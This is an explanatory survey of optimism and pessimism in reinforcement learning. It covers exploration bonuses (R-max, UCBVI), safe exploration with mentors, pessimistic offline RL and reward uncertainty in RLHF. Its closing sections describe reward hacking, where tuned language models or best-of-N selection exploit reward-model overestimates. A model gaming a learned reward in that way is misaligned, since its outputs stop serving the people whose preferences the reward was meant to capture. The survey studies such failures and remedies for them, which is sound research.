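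The paper proves that the action values and both bounds converge to Q* if the agent keeps visiting every state and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. Before they converge, the bounds are averages of samples, and they can be wrong or too loose to have any effect. In a small example, they started at −20 and 20 and had no effect in the first episode, but by the 58th they kept the action values close to the true ones.

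The experiments compared the bounded method with ordinary Q-learning and three variants on two grids with random wind and three car-sharing problems. On the grids, the bounded method collected clearly more reward than the others. On the car-sharing problems, double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of values to avoid overestimating, led for the first 20,000 steps, then the bounded method overtook it. On one of the grids, two of the other variants ended with slightly more accurate values.

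A further test used 15 combinations of learning rate and exploration settings and left out double Q-learning. In all 15, the bounded method reduced its error to 20%, 5% and 1% in the fewest steps and the least computing time. In five, another variant reached 50% error sooner, probably because the bounds are still loose early on.

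## How does optimism help an agent learn an unknown environment, and when is it dangerous?

An optimistic agent gives an untried action the highest value that the evidence allows, so it tries the action unless it already knows a better one. If the result is worse than expected, the agent lowers its estimate and tries something else, as the optimist in the running example did with C. This works well when the agent can recover from bad results, but it is dangerous when one bad action does permanent harm, because the agent tries that action too.

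### Twenty correct moves in a row

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a chain of 20 positions. In each position, one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the only reward is 1 for getting past the last position, so the agent has to make 20 correct moves in a row. An agent that acts at random succeeds, on average, once in about a million (2²⁰) episodes.

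An optimistic agent assumes that an action it hasn't tried in a position gives the highest possible reward. Even if its first guess in every position is wrong, it makes each mistake only once. It learns both actions in the first five positions during the first episode. Later positions take longer because it has to walk further to reach them. It gets its first reward in the 15th episode, after 300 steps.

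Laidlaw and colleagues give a general limit on the number of steps that R-max, an optimistic algorithm described below, needs to learn a task without randomness. The limit is the number of states times the number of actions times the horizon, which here is 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 steps, or 40 episodes. The agent never predicts a return lower than the best possible one, and if it tries nothing new in an episode, its return is exactly what it predicted. So in every episode that falls short of the best return, the agent must try a new combination of state and action, and there are only 40 of these.

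The agent has to recognise when it is back at the start. If every sequence of moves led to a different state, no algorithm could do much better than trying sequences one by one. The agent would then need about 10 million steps for a 50% chance of finding the reward, according to Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case result.

### R-max

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, proved that optimism leads to near-optimal behaviour in a reasonable time. Before that, textbooks had treated it as a useful trick. Their agent works as follows:

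1. Assume that every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where every action gives Rmax forever.
2. Work out the best policy under these assumptions and follow it.
3. Record what happens. After enough tries of an action in a state, replace the assumptions about it with the observed reward and the observed frequencies of the next states.
4. Work out a new policy and continue.

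The agent always follows the best policy for its model, and the model overestimates the value of whatever the agent hasn't learned about yet. The agent therefore explores without having to make a separate decision to explore.

When outcomes are random, a policy reaches something unknown within H steps with some probability p. If it doesn't, the model's prediction is right, apart from small errors in the observed frequencies. If it does, the model overrates the return by at most H × Rmax. Since the prediction is at least the optimal value,

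regret ≤ p × H × Rmax

With H = 20, Rmax = 1 and p = 1%, the regret is at most 0.2. The agent can lose a lot only when it has a good chance of learning something, and the amount it can learn is limited. Brafman and Tennenholtz used this to prove that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the planning horizon.

The polynomial can still be enormous. For N states, a planning horizon of T steps and an allowed loss of ε per step, the proof requires more than (4NT × Rmax/ε)³ tries of each action in each state. If N and T are 20, Rmax is 1 and ε is 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹² tries. If the environment has no randomness, trying each action once in each state is enough.

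### UCBVI and its bonus

R-max ignores what it has seen of an action until it has enough tries. A bonus that shrinks with every try makes use of the data sooner. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm of this kind called UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration. Before each episode of H steps, the agent estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from observed frequencies. It then works backwards from the last step and calculates

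Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + b(s, a)

where V(s′) is the highest Q in the next state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent lowers any value above H to H, and it also gives H to every action it hasn't tried. During the episode it always takes the action with the highest Q. The simpler of the two bonuses in the paper is

b(s, a) = 7HL / √N(s, a), with L = ln(5SAT/δ)

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N because the error in an average of N samples shrinks at that rate. The factor L makes the bonus large enough to cover the estimation error for every state, action and episode at once.

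To bound the regret, one first shows that the values are optimistic. After the last step, the estimate and the optimal value are both zero. If V is at least V* at one step, then at the step before it

r + Σ P̂V + b ≥ r + Σ P̂V* + b ≥ r + Σ PV*

The second inequality holds because the bonus is at least as large as the error from using P̂ instead of the true probabilities P. The right-hand side is the optimal action value, so the estimate is optimistic at this step too, and the same argument applies to each earlier step.

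The regret in an episode is therefore at most the agent's disappointment. Apart from smaller terms, the disappointment is at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, once for the bonuses themselves and once for the errors they cover. Over n tries of one action in one state, the 1/√N factors in the bonuses add up to at most 2√n. Over T steps, the sum of these limits is largest when the agent tries all SA state-action pairs equally often, which gives 2√(SAT). Ignoring logarithms, the total regret therefore grows at most in proportion to H√(SAT). Four times as many episodes double this bound, so the bound on the average regret per episode halves.

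The paper's other bonus replaces H with a measure of how much the next state's value varies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the expected sum of these variances over an episode is at most H², rather than the H³ obtained by bounding each step's variance by H². The variances add up in expectation to the variance of the whole return, which is at most H² because the return lies between 0 and H. The smaller sum lowers the regret bound to √(HSAT), the same optimal rate as EULER's.

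The constants in the proof are far too large for small tasks. In a task the size of the chain, with 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the simple bonus is about 2,550/√N. It stays above 20, the largest possible value, until the agent has tried an action about 16,000 times in the same state. Until then every estimate is 20, so the agent can't tell which actions it has tried less. The better bonus reaches its best rate only after H³S³A steps, which is 6.4 million episodes here. A random agent would find the reward about six times in that many episodes. Chen and colleagues present a successor, MVP, that addresses this problem, and report that algorithms that learn a model now achieve the optimal rate even with little data.

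### A little less optimism

The logarithmic factor L in the bonus stays the same however many times the agent has tried an action. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) show in *Closing the Log Gap* that this fixed factor adds unnecessary regret. In their algorithm, the factor shrinks as the agent tries an action more often, so an estimate may sometimes fall below the optimal value. They bound the losses from underestimates and from overestimates.

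A parameter B determines how long the logarithm stays large. Over K episodes, apart from constants and smaller terms, the two losses are at most

- too low: H²K/√B
- too high: HSA√B + H²K/√B

A larger B reduces the first loss but increases the HSA√B part of the second. Setting HSA√B equal to H²K/√B gives B = HK/(SA), which makes the total regret proportional to √(H³SAK). This is the lowest rate that any algorithm can guarantee when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Earlier algorithms all exceeded it by some power of a logarithm. The new one reaches it when the number of episodes is large enough, so occasional slight pessimism is better than guaranteed optimism for keeping average regret low.

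A larger bonus can still be useful to someone who worries more about rare disasters than about average performance. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses bonuses that grow with a power of the number of episodes. These bonuses increase expected regret but make very large regret less likely.

### Optimism about the model and about values

R-max is optimistic about its model of the task, while UCBVI adds optimism directly to the values. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a broad class of methods of the first kind can be rewritten as methods of the second kind. Suppose an agent considers every set of transition probabilities p that is close enough to its estimate P̂, and plans with the most favourable one. It gets the same values by planning with P̂ and adding the bonus

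b(s, a) = the largest value of Σ [p(s′) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) over all allowed p

For example, an agent estimates that a door leads to a room worth 10 half the time and otherwise to a room worth 0. The data allow the chance of the good room to be as high as 70%. The door is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 under the most favourable model and 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the estimated model. Adding a bonus of (0.7 − 0.5) × 10 = 2 to the estimated value also gives 7. If both rooms were worth 10, the bonus would be zero, because it wouldn't matter which room the agent reached.

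To prove this, Neu and Pike-Burke treat planning as a choice of how often to visit each state and take each action. When the probabilities are also open to choice, the problem contains a product of two unknowns, which makes it hard to solve. They replace the product with a single new variable, which makes the problem convex. Its dual, an equivalent problem in terms of values, is the Bellman equation with the bonus added. Researchers can therefore reason about a set of plausible models and still compute the policy efficiently with bonuses.

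An agent can also get its optimism from random draws. *OPSRL-SSP* draws several models that fit the data and uses the most favourable draw for each action. It also adds an imaginary state that is better than any real one, and the chance of reaching this state shrinks as data accumulate. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal with no time limit, the method's regret grows at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

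### When almost every state is new

A robot with a camera rarely sees the same image twice. If it counts visits to each image, nearly every count is zero and every action gets the maximum bonus, so optimism doesn't help it choose between actions. The bonus has to account for what the agent has learned in similar states.

One solution is to describe each state with d features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) compares how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs SAH³/ε² episodes with a table of states and d³H⁴/ε² with linear features. Linear features require fewer episodes once SA exceeds d³H. With ten features and 20 steps per episode, that happens above 20,000 state-action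 pairs. But the guarantee doesn't hold if the features don't fit the task, and Steier warns against applying it to arbitrary features from a neural network.

Another solution is to reuse knowledge where part of the task stays the same. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) studies tasks with several stages, such as fetching a key before opening a door. R-max would learn how to move around the building separately for each stage. The paper's algorithm, QR-Max, learns the movements once and keeps a separate record of what completes each stage. With 225 locations, four actions and ten stages, R-max has 9,000 combinations to learn. QR-Max has 900 for movement and at most 2,250 for the stages, and each stage combination needs only one observation if the stages follow fixed rules. In the paper's tests,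 QR-Max needed between a tenth and a hundredth as much experience as R-max or UCBVI. A variant for continuous states groups similar states and counts visits to each group.

An agent that uses neural networks can estimate its uncertainty by training several models and comparing their predictions. It can then be optimistic by using the highest prediction, but that prediction may be high only because the model is wrong. For example, suppose an action is worth 2, nine models predict about 2 and a tenth predicts 9. The agent takes this action instead of one that it knows is worth 6. If the agent stored its estimates in a table, experience would soon correct the 9, but in a network, correcting one error can create another elsewhere, so the agent may keep choosing actions because of accidental overestimates.

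Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this problem in simulated control tasks. Their agent kept following its least accurate models, and much of the experience it collected was useless or harmful. When they made the agent less likely to exploit these models, it matched the best methods of the time.

They also studied a version of UCBVI that replaces the bonus with random noise. The noise is larger where the agent has less data, and the agent uses the highest of several draws. This version is easier to combine with neural networks because it doesn't require counting visits. Its regret bound is proven only for tables and is √(HS) times UCBVI's, or 20 times in a task the size of the chain.

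Many practical algorithms, such as PPO, explore by acting partly at random rather than by using optimism. Tests by Laidlaw and colleagues showed that this is often enough. Optimism matters most in tasks like the chain, where random actions almost never lead to a reward.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose the wrong action in the fourth position of the chain destroys the agent permanently. An R-max agent will try that action even if it guesses right in every position in its first episode and collects the reward of 1. It assumes that an untried action gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, so it estimates the fatal action's value at 17, compared with only 1 for the path it already knows.

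Brafman and Tennenholtz recognised this problem and pointed out that a learner without prior knowledge can't know that an action is good until it has compared that action with the alternatives. They considered their results mainly relevant to tasks where the agent can get from any state to any other. UCBVI avoids the problem by assuming that every episode starts afresh, so a fatal mistake loses at most the reward of one episode. This assumption is reasonable in a simulator or a board game, but not for a surgical robot.

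Pessimism alone doesn't solve the problem either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a task called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't know in advance which is which, so no agent can guarantee a good result. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with the best policy from the state it has already reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell makes no further mistakes, because all its actions are equally bad.

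Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the danger extends beyond agents that use explicit optimism. Their theorem covers agents that are guaranteed to eventually become optimal in any environment a computer could simulate. As long as its rewards stay below the maximum, such an agent can never rule out that some untested behaviour would bring more, so it has to keep testing. Every possible event then either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

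The reason is that small risks add up. If each test has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tests. The theorem assumes that the agent never finds a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. It also applies only to agents with this very strong guarantee, so its conclusion need not hold for an agent designed to meet a weaker one.

### Pessimism with a mentor

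Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give up on optimality and aim for an agent that does at least as well as a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold, then picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome across those models. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a model in which a bridge is safe and 8% to one in which the bridge will collapse. With a threshold of 95%, it has to consider both models and stays off the bridge, but with a threshold of 85%, it considers only the first and crosses.

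Such an agent would learn little by itself, so it sometimes lets the mentor choose the action. To decide when, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the chance of handing over control falls to zero. They also prove that the agent can be made cautious enough that, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, it never causes certain kinds of event that have not happened before. The designers don't need to list the dangerous events in advance. However, the agent is a theoretical ideal, because working out its beliefs takes far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism,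 planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

### Learning when to ask

A practical agent needs a simpler rule for when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor for help and aims only to avoid catastrophe. Its score is the product of its chances of surviving each round, so a 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows a rule from a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can learn it while asking less and less often, and its chance of survival approaches the mentor's.

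The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this result to agents that also want high reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor before acting in unfamiliar ones. This works if what the agent has learned in one state also applies to similar states. Over time, its average regret per step compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

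They can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the average regret shrinks in proportion to

1 / T^(1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps. With one number, it takes 16 times as many steps to halve the bound. With ten numbers, it takes about 4 million times as many. The guarantee also depends on how the agent measures similarity. If a patient with a dangerous allergy looks much like earlier patients who had none, the agent may not ask.

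An agent that only imitates its mentor can't do better than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe earlier work by Kosoy (2019) in which an agent can do better by learning from the mentor which actions are safe, then working out for itself which of them is best. The mentor must never take an unsafe action and must have some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's proof also requires a finite number of states and a finite list of possible worlds that includes the real one.

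## When should an agent that plans from fixed data be pessimistic?

An agent that plans from fixed data should usually be pessimistic if the data include plenty of experience with at least one good way to act. Fixed data are records that the agent can't add to, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and learning from them is called offline reinforcement learning. Optimism can do better when the data cover only bad options, because the good ones are then among those rarely tried.

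With fixed data, nothing corrects the agent's mistakes. In the running example, the optimist moved on to D only after trying C. If it had to commit to one action in advance, it would choose C and stay with it. (A value function that an agent trains on live experience can also drift too high, but new experience corrects at least some of the error.)

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

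Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the data contain one reward for each, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the agent picks the highest, which is too high by 1.54 on average. With 100 actions, the average error is 2.51. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Uneven data make overestimation worse, as Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* An action with one sample can easily have an average far above its true value, while an action with 100 samples rarely does. A bad action may therefore have the highest average only because it has so few samples. In a task with several steps, the agent takes a maximum at every step, and each inflated value raises the estimates for earlier states.

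Overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove that for any policy x

regret ≤ loss from using x + underestimate of x + largest overestimate of any policy

The first two terms are small if the agent's estimate is about right for one good policy, but the last is small only if the agent doesn't greatly overrate any policy. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have far more bad policies than good ones, and that the agent can learn the values of only a few policies from the data. An agent that trusts its estimates will then overrate some bad policies and probably choose one. This can happen even with almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy, because those data don't show how bad the other policies are.

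### One choice in numbers

Suppose hospital records show that an old treatment cured 60% of 400 patients, and a new one cured three of four. The agent subtracts a penalty of 1/√n if it is pessimistic and adds the same amount as a bonus if it is optimistic, where n is the number of patients:

| Treatment | Patients | Average | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
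| New | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The pessimist chooses the old treatment, while the optimist and a neutral agent that compares the averages choose the new one. Four patients are too few to show which choice is right. A treatment that cures 50% of patients has a 31% chance of curing at least three out of four, and one that cures 90% has a 34% chance of curing three or fewer.

If the agent could keep learning, optimism would do little harm. Suppose the new treatment really cures 50% of patients. The optimist gives it to about 53 more patients before its total falls below 0.65, then returns to the old treatment. This loses about five cures. With fixed data, the optimist gives the new treatment to everyone and loses 100 cures per 1,000 patients.

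The pessimist can lose more. If the new treatment really cures 90%, the pessimist misses 300 cures per 1,000 patients. No result from four patients could have changed its choice, because even four cures would have given an estimate of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the new treatment's average is 0.75, the pessimist chooses it only when the records include more than 25 patients who received it.

### Pessimistic value iteration

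Jin and colleagues extend this rule to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last of H steps and works backwards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step it does the following for every state:

1. For each action, estimate from the data the next reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a).
3. Raise any negative result to 0, and lower any result that exceeds the number of steps left to that number.
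4. Choose the action with the highest result, and use this result as the state's value.

This is UCBVI with the bonus subtracted instead of added, and it runs only once because no new data arrive. The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the first step for every state and action at once. When the agent keeps its values in a table, a penalty proportional to H/√n is large enough, up to logarithmic factors.

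The guarantee is

regret ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ(s, a) along the best policy's path

Because the penalty is at least as large as the error, the agent's values form an improvable lower bound. By the pessimist's regret inequality, regret then depends only on how far the estimates fall short along the best policy's path. The shortfall at each step is at most 2Γ, because the penalty subtracts Γ and the estimate may already have been too low by up to Γ.

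If the best policy takes three steps with a penalty of 0.05 at each, regret is at most 0.3, even if the data contain nothing about the other actions. In the treatment example, if the penalties are at least as large as the errors, regret is at most 0.1 when the old treatment is best. When the new one is best, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

An optimistic agent that learns live has a similar limit, but that limit adds up the bonuses along the agent's own path, and these shrink as it revisits the same states. The pessimistic agent's limit shrinks only if someone supplies more data about the best policy's path. If K recorded episodes cover that path well, the limit falls in proportion to 1/√K. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on the pessimistic agent's limit by more than a factor that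 depends on the number of features and steps.

A penalty of H/√n is often larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a smaller penalty that, like UCBVI's better bonus, depends on how much the next reward plus the value of the next state varies in the data. With H = 20 steps and n = 400 samples, H/√n is 1. If that sum has a standard deviation of 2, the main part of the smaller penalty is 0.1.

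### How much the data must cover

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes data that cover one good policy from data that cover every policy. Covering every policy is rarely realistic. In Go, for example, almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the data would have to include almost every position.

A common measure of coverage compares how often the good policy takes an action in a state with how often that combination appears in the data. If the combination occurs 50% of the time under the policy and 1% of the time in the data, the ratio is 50, and the agent needs about 50 times as much data as it would if the good policy had collected it. If the combination never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite. Steier recommends estimating coverage before using a learned policy and, if coverage is poor, estimating a range for the policy's value and waiting for more data.

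Che's overview lists data that cover one good policy as sufficient when rewards and transitions are linear in the features. But when the only other assumption is that the agent's class of functions can represent the value of one policy, such data can be insufficient no matter how the agent uses them.

### Why pessimism is no safer in the worst case

The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration doesn't prove that pessimism beats other rules. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared the rules in a bandit task, where the agent chooses one of k options from fixed data. Each rule takes the option with the highest

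average + c/√n

where c is negative for a pessimist, zero for a neutral agent and positive for an optimist.

A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a lower worst-case regret, given how many samples each option has. Xiao and colleagues proved that all three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as c lies between −√(2 log(k/δ)) and √(2 log(k/δ)). Their regret is then at most

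12 √(log(k/δ) / n_min)

where n_min is the number of samples of the option with the fewest, and δ is a number that depends on k and n_min. Option values lie between 0 and 1, so with two options this limit tells us something only if both have more than about 210 samples.

All three rules have the same worst case, because the option with the fewest samples might be the best one, which a pessimistic agent would avoid, or a bad one, which an optimistic agent would pick. Choosing between the rules therefore requires some idea of which options the data cover.

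### Which options need many samples

Xiao and colleagues next derived limits that depend on the particular task. Let wᵢ = √(8 log(k/δ)/nᵢ), which is small when option i has many samples. Apart from a small extra term, regret is at most the following for every option i:

- pessimist: loss from choosing i + wᵢ
- optimist: loss from choosing i + the largest wⱼ among options worse than i

The pessimistic agent needs many samples of one good option, while the optimistic agent needs many samples of every option worse than some good one, so that none of them looks better than it really is. The neutral agent's limit for each option is the average of the pessimistic and optimistic agents' limits, so it is always at least as high as the lower of the two.

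Suppose some options are good and the rest are bad, and only one group has many samples:

| Options with many samples | Pessimist chooses | Optimist chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The good ones | A good one | A bad one |
| The bad ones | A bad one | A good one |

Competent people tend to repeat what works, so their records usually resemble the first row. The second row would fit records of a long series of failures in which a few promising options were hardly tried.

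Xiao and colleagues also compared the limits when chance decides which options have many samples. In their Proposition 1, m of the k options have unlimited samples and the rest have one each, and every set of m options is equally likely. The pessimist's limit is lower than the optimist's with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

With ten options, five of them well sampled, the pessimist has the lower limit on its loss in 251 of the 252 ways to choose the five, or 99.6%. The optimist has the lower limit only if those are the five worst. For example, if the well-sampled options rank 2nd, 5th, 6th, 7th and 9th, the pessimist's limit is the loss from taking the 2nd best. The optimist's limit is the loss from taking the worst, which has only one sample and might look good by chance.

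The 99.6% compares these limits, not actual regret. The optimist might take the best option instead of the worst. If its single samples are so noisy that it picks almost at random among the five options with one sample each, it still picks a better option than the pessimist about one time in six. With two options the formula gives only 50%, and the assumption that every set is equally likely may be wrong for real data.

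Simulations showed the same broad pattern for actual regret. With 100 options, the pessimist did best when the data contained many samples of the best or the tenth-best option and few of the others. The optimist did best when the data contained very few samples of the best option, or of the ten best, and more of the rest. With two options, the pessimist and the optimist each did best in half the cases. Xiao and colleagues also generated up to 10,000 cases for each number of options, with a half or a quarter of the options well sampled. As the number of options grew, the share of cases in which the pessimist did best quickly approached 100%.

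### A criterion that favours pessimism

Some bandit algorithms that collect their own data are close to the best possible in every task in the long run. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule for fixed data can achieve this. With two options, for example, a rule that favours the first does better when that option is best, but worse when it isn't. For any rule, another minimax optimal rule does better in some case, and the ratio between their regrets can grow without limit as the data increase. The difference between their regrets may still be small, because the regret of every minimax optimal rule shrinks.

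They then proposed a criterion that does separate the rules. It divides regret by the difficulty of the case, defined as the error in estimating the best option's value when it is already known which option is best. The pessimist's ratio never exceeds a constant times √log n, where n is the total number of samples. The neutral agent's and the optimist's ratios can exceed that bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

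The criterion sets a low standard when the best option has few samples, which is when a pessimistic planner does badly. Pessimism therefore does well on this criterion partly because of how it defines difficulty. The criterion suits a planner who wants good results whenever the data contain good evidence about the best option and accepts poor results otherwise.

### When caution goes too far

Buckman and colleagues soften pessimism by multiplying the penalty by a number α between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's estimate could be off by 0.05 for the best policy and by up to 0.5 for others. The limit on regret becomes

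(1 + α) × 0.05 + (1 − α) × 0.5

which is 0.55 without a penalty and 0.10 with the full penalty. Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between the extremes. Their bound doesn't support this, since it is never higher at α = 1 than at any smaller α. But the bound concerns the worst case, so a smaller penalty may do better in an ordinary task.

A cruder form of caution penalises any difference from the behaviour in the data. It needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Adding many random runs to a few expert ones makes an agent that imitates the data perform worse, while an agent that penalises uncertainty still does about as well as the experts.

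An agent can also become cautious too early in a plan. MOReL, a planner from 2020, builds a model from the data. In this model, every action whose result MOReL can't predict well leads to an imaginary state with the lowest possible reward forever, the reverse of the imaginary state in R-max.

*Don't Be Pessimistic Too Early* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small tree of choices. In a simplified version, the left door leads to a reward of 1, and the right door leads to a corridor with two exits. The agent knows from the data that one exit leads to a reward of 2 and the other to 10, but not which exit it will come out of. MOReL's planner goes left to avoid the unknown, even though both exits on the right lead to a higher reward.

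Wang and colleagues let the planner look up to K steps past an uncertain action before applying the full penalty:

1. Find the states that the model predicts the agent could reach exactly k steps later, starting with k = 1.
2. If the model is reliable in all of them, assume that the agent arrives in the worst one. Give it the lowest possible reward in each state on the way there.
3. If the model isn't reliable in all of them, try the next k. If no k up to K works, treat the action as a disaster, as MOReL does.

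Suppose the lowest reward is −10 and γ is 0.9. MOReL assigns the state after an uncertain action a value of −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100. If the model is reliable again three steps after the action, and the worst state there has a value of 20, the new value is −10 − 9 + 0.81 × 20 = −2.8. The estimate is still pessimistic, but a large reward after the uncertain steps can now outweigh the low rewards assumed during them.

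Wang and colleagues prove that their limit on regret never gets worse as K increases, and that K = 0 gives MOReL's limit. The proof assumes that the model's predictions include every state the agent could really reach after k steps. That is a strong assumption when the model can't predict an action's result well. If the corridor had a third exit over a cliff that never appeared in the data, the new planner would walk into it and MOReL's would not. In their tests, the new method did better than earlier ones in grid tasks and on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, though a larger K can take more computation.

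### Language models and learned rewards

Tuning a language model on human feedback raises the same problem. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores are estimates from fixed data, so some are too high, and tuning also steers the language model towards those answers. This kind of reward hacking is a case of the optimizer's curse.

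*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) applied pessimistic value iteration to rewards learned from human choices. It proved that regret still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, although the agent never observes a reward. The penalty must account for errors in the learned reward as well as in the transition probabilities.

Picking the best of several answers has the same weakness as tuning. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as N increased, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Larger sets of answers included more that the reward model scored too highly.

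Their remedy reverses a method for encouraging exploration. Some agents that learn live get a "curiosity" bonus for states where a small network predicts badly, because bad predictions suggest that the state is new. Yu and colleagues train such a network on typical answers, to predict the reward model's internal features. They then subtract its prediction error from the score, so unusual answers lose points. They trained it only on GSM8K but also tested it on harder problems. The accuracies at N = 512 were:

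| Problems | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

In the middle column, the program ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical answer. That alone gave most of the improvement on GSM8K. On the harder sets, adding the score back made the results worse. The value estimate was so poor on those sets that imitation worked better than maximising the estimate, even with a penalty.

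One example suggests that some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 and a short, correct one 976th. With the penalty, the long answer fell to 996th and the short one rose to first, but the short answer also followed the required format and the long one didn't.

The small network also needs to be bad at predicting unfamiliar answers. Larger networks predicted the features better but gave slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K, probably because they predicted unfamiliar answers well too.

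Yu and colleagues consider an earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2025) too conservative. That method keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to what the language model normally writes. It stops accuracy from falling as N grows, but it rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

### How large should the penalty be?

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from β, the strength of the term that keeps the tuned model close to the original. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the pessimistic reward is

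average − variance/(2β)

The same formula with a plus sign gives an optimistic reward. For other distributions, the pessimistic reward is −β log(average of e^(−r/β)), where r is each reward model's score.

Three existing rules are special cases of the general formula. The formula approaches the average score as β grows, and the lowest score from any reward model as β approaches zero. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which is correct when the scores follow a bell curve.

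Suppose eight reward models give an answer 4 points and two give it 0, so the average is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56:

| β | General formula | Average − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

At β = 0.25 the variance penalty is too pessimistic, because it puts the reward below the lowest of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default when there are few reward models, because little can be learned from a small sample about the shape of the distribution beyond its variance. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

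These results are theoretical, and they depend on the reward models giving different scores where they are wrong. If all ten models learned from the same data to overrate long answers, the variance would be small, and so would the penalty.

Developers can also fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic, as in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025).

### One term with two signs

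Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid measuring uncertainty altogether. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that minimises

misfit to the comparisons − sign × w × J*(r)

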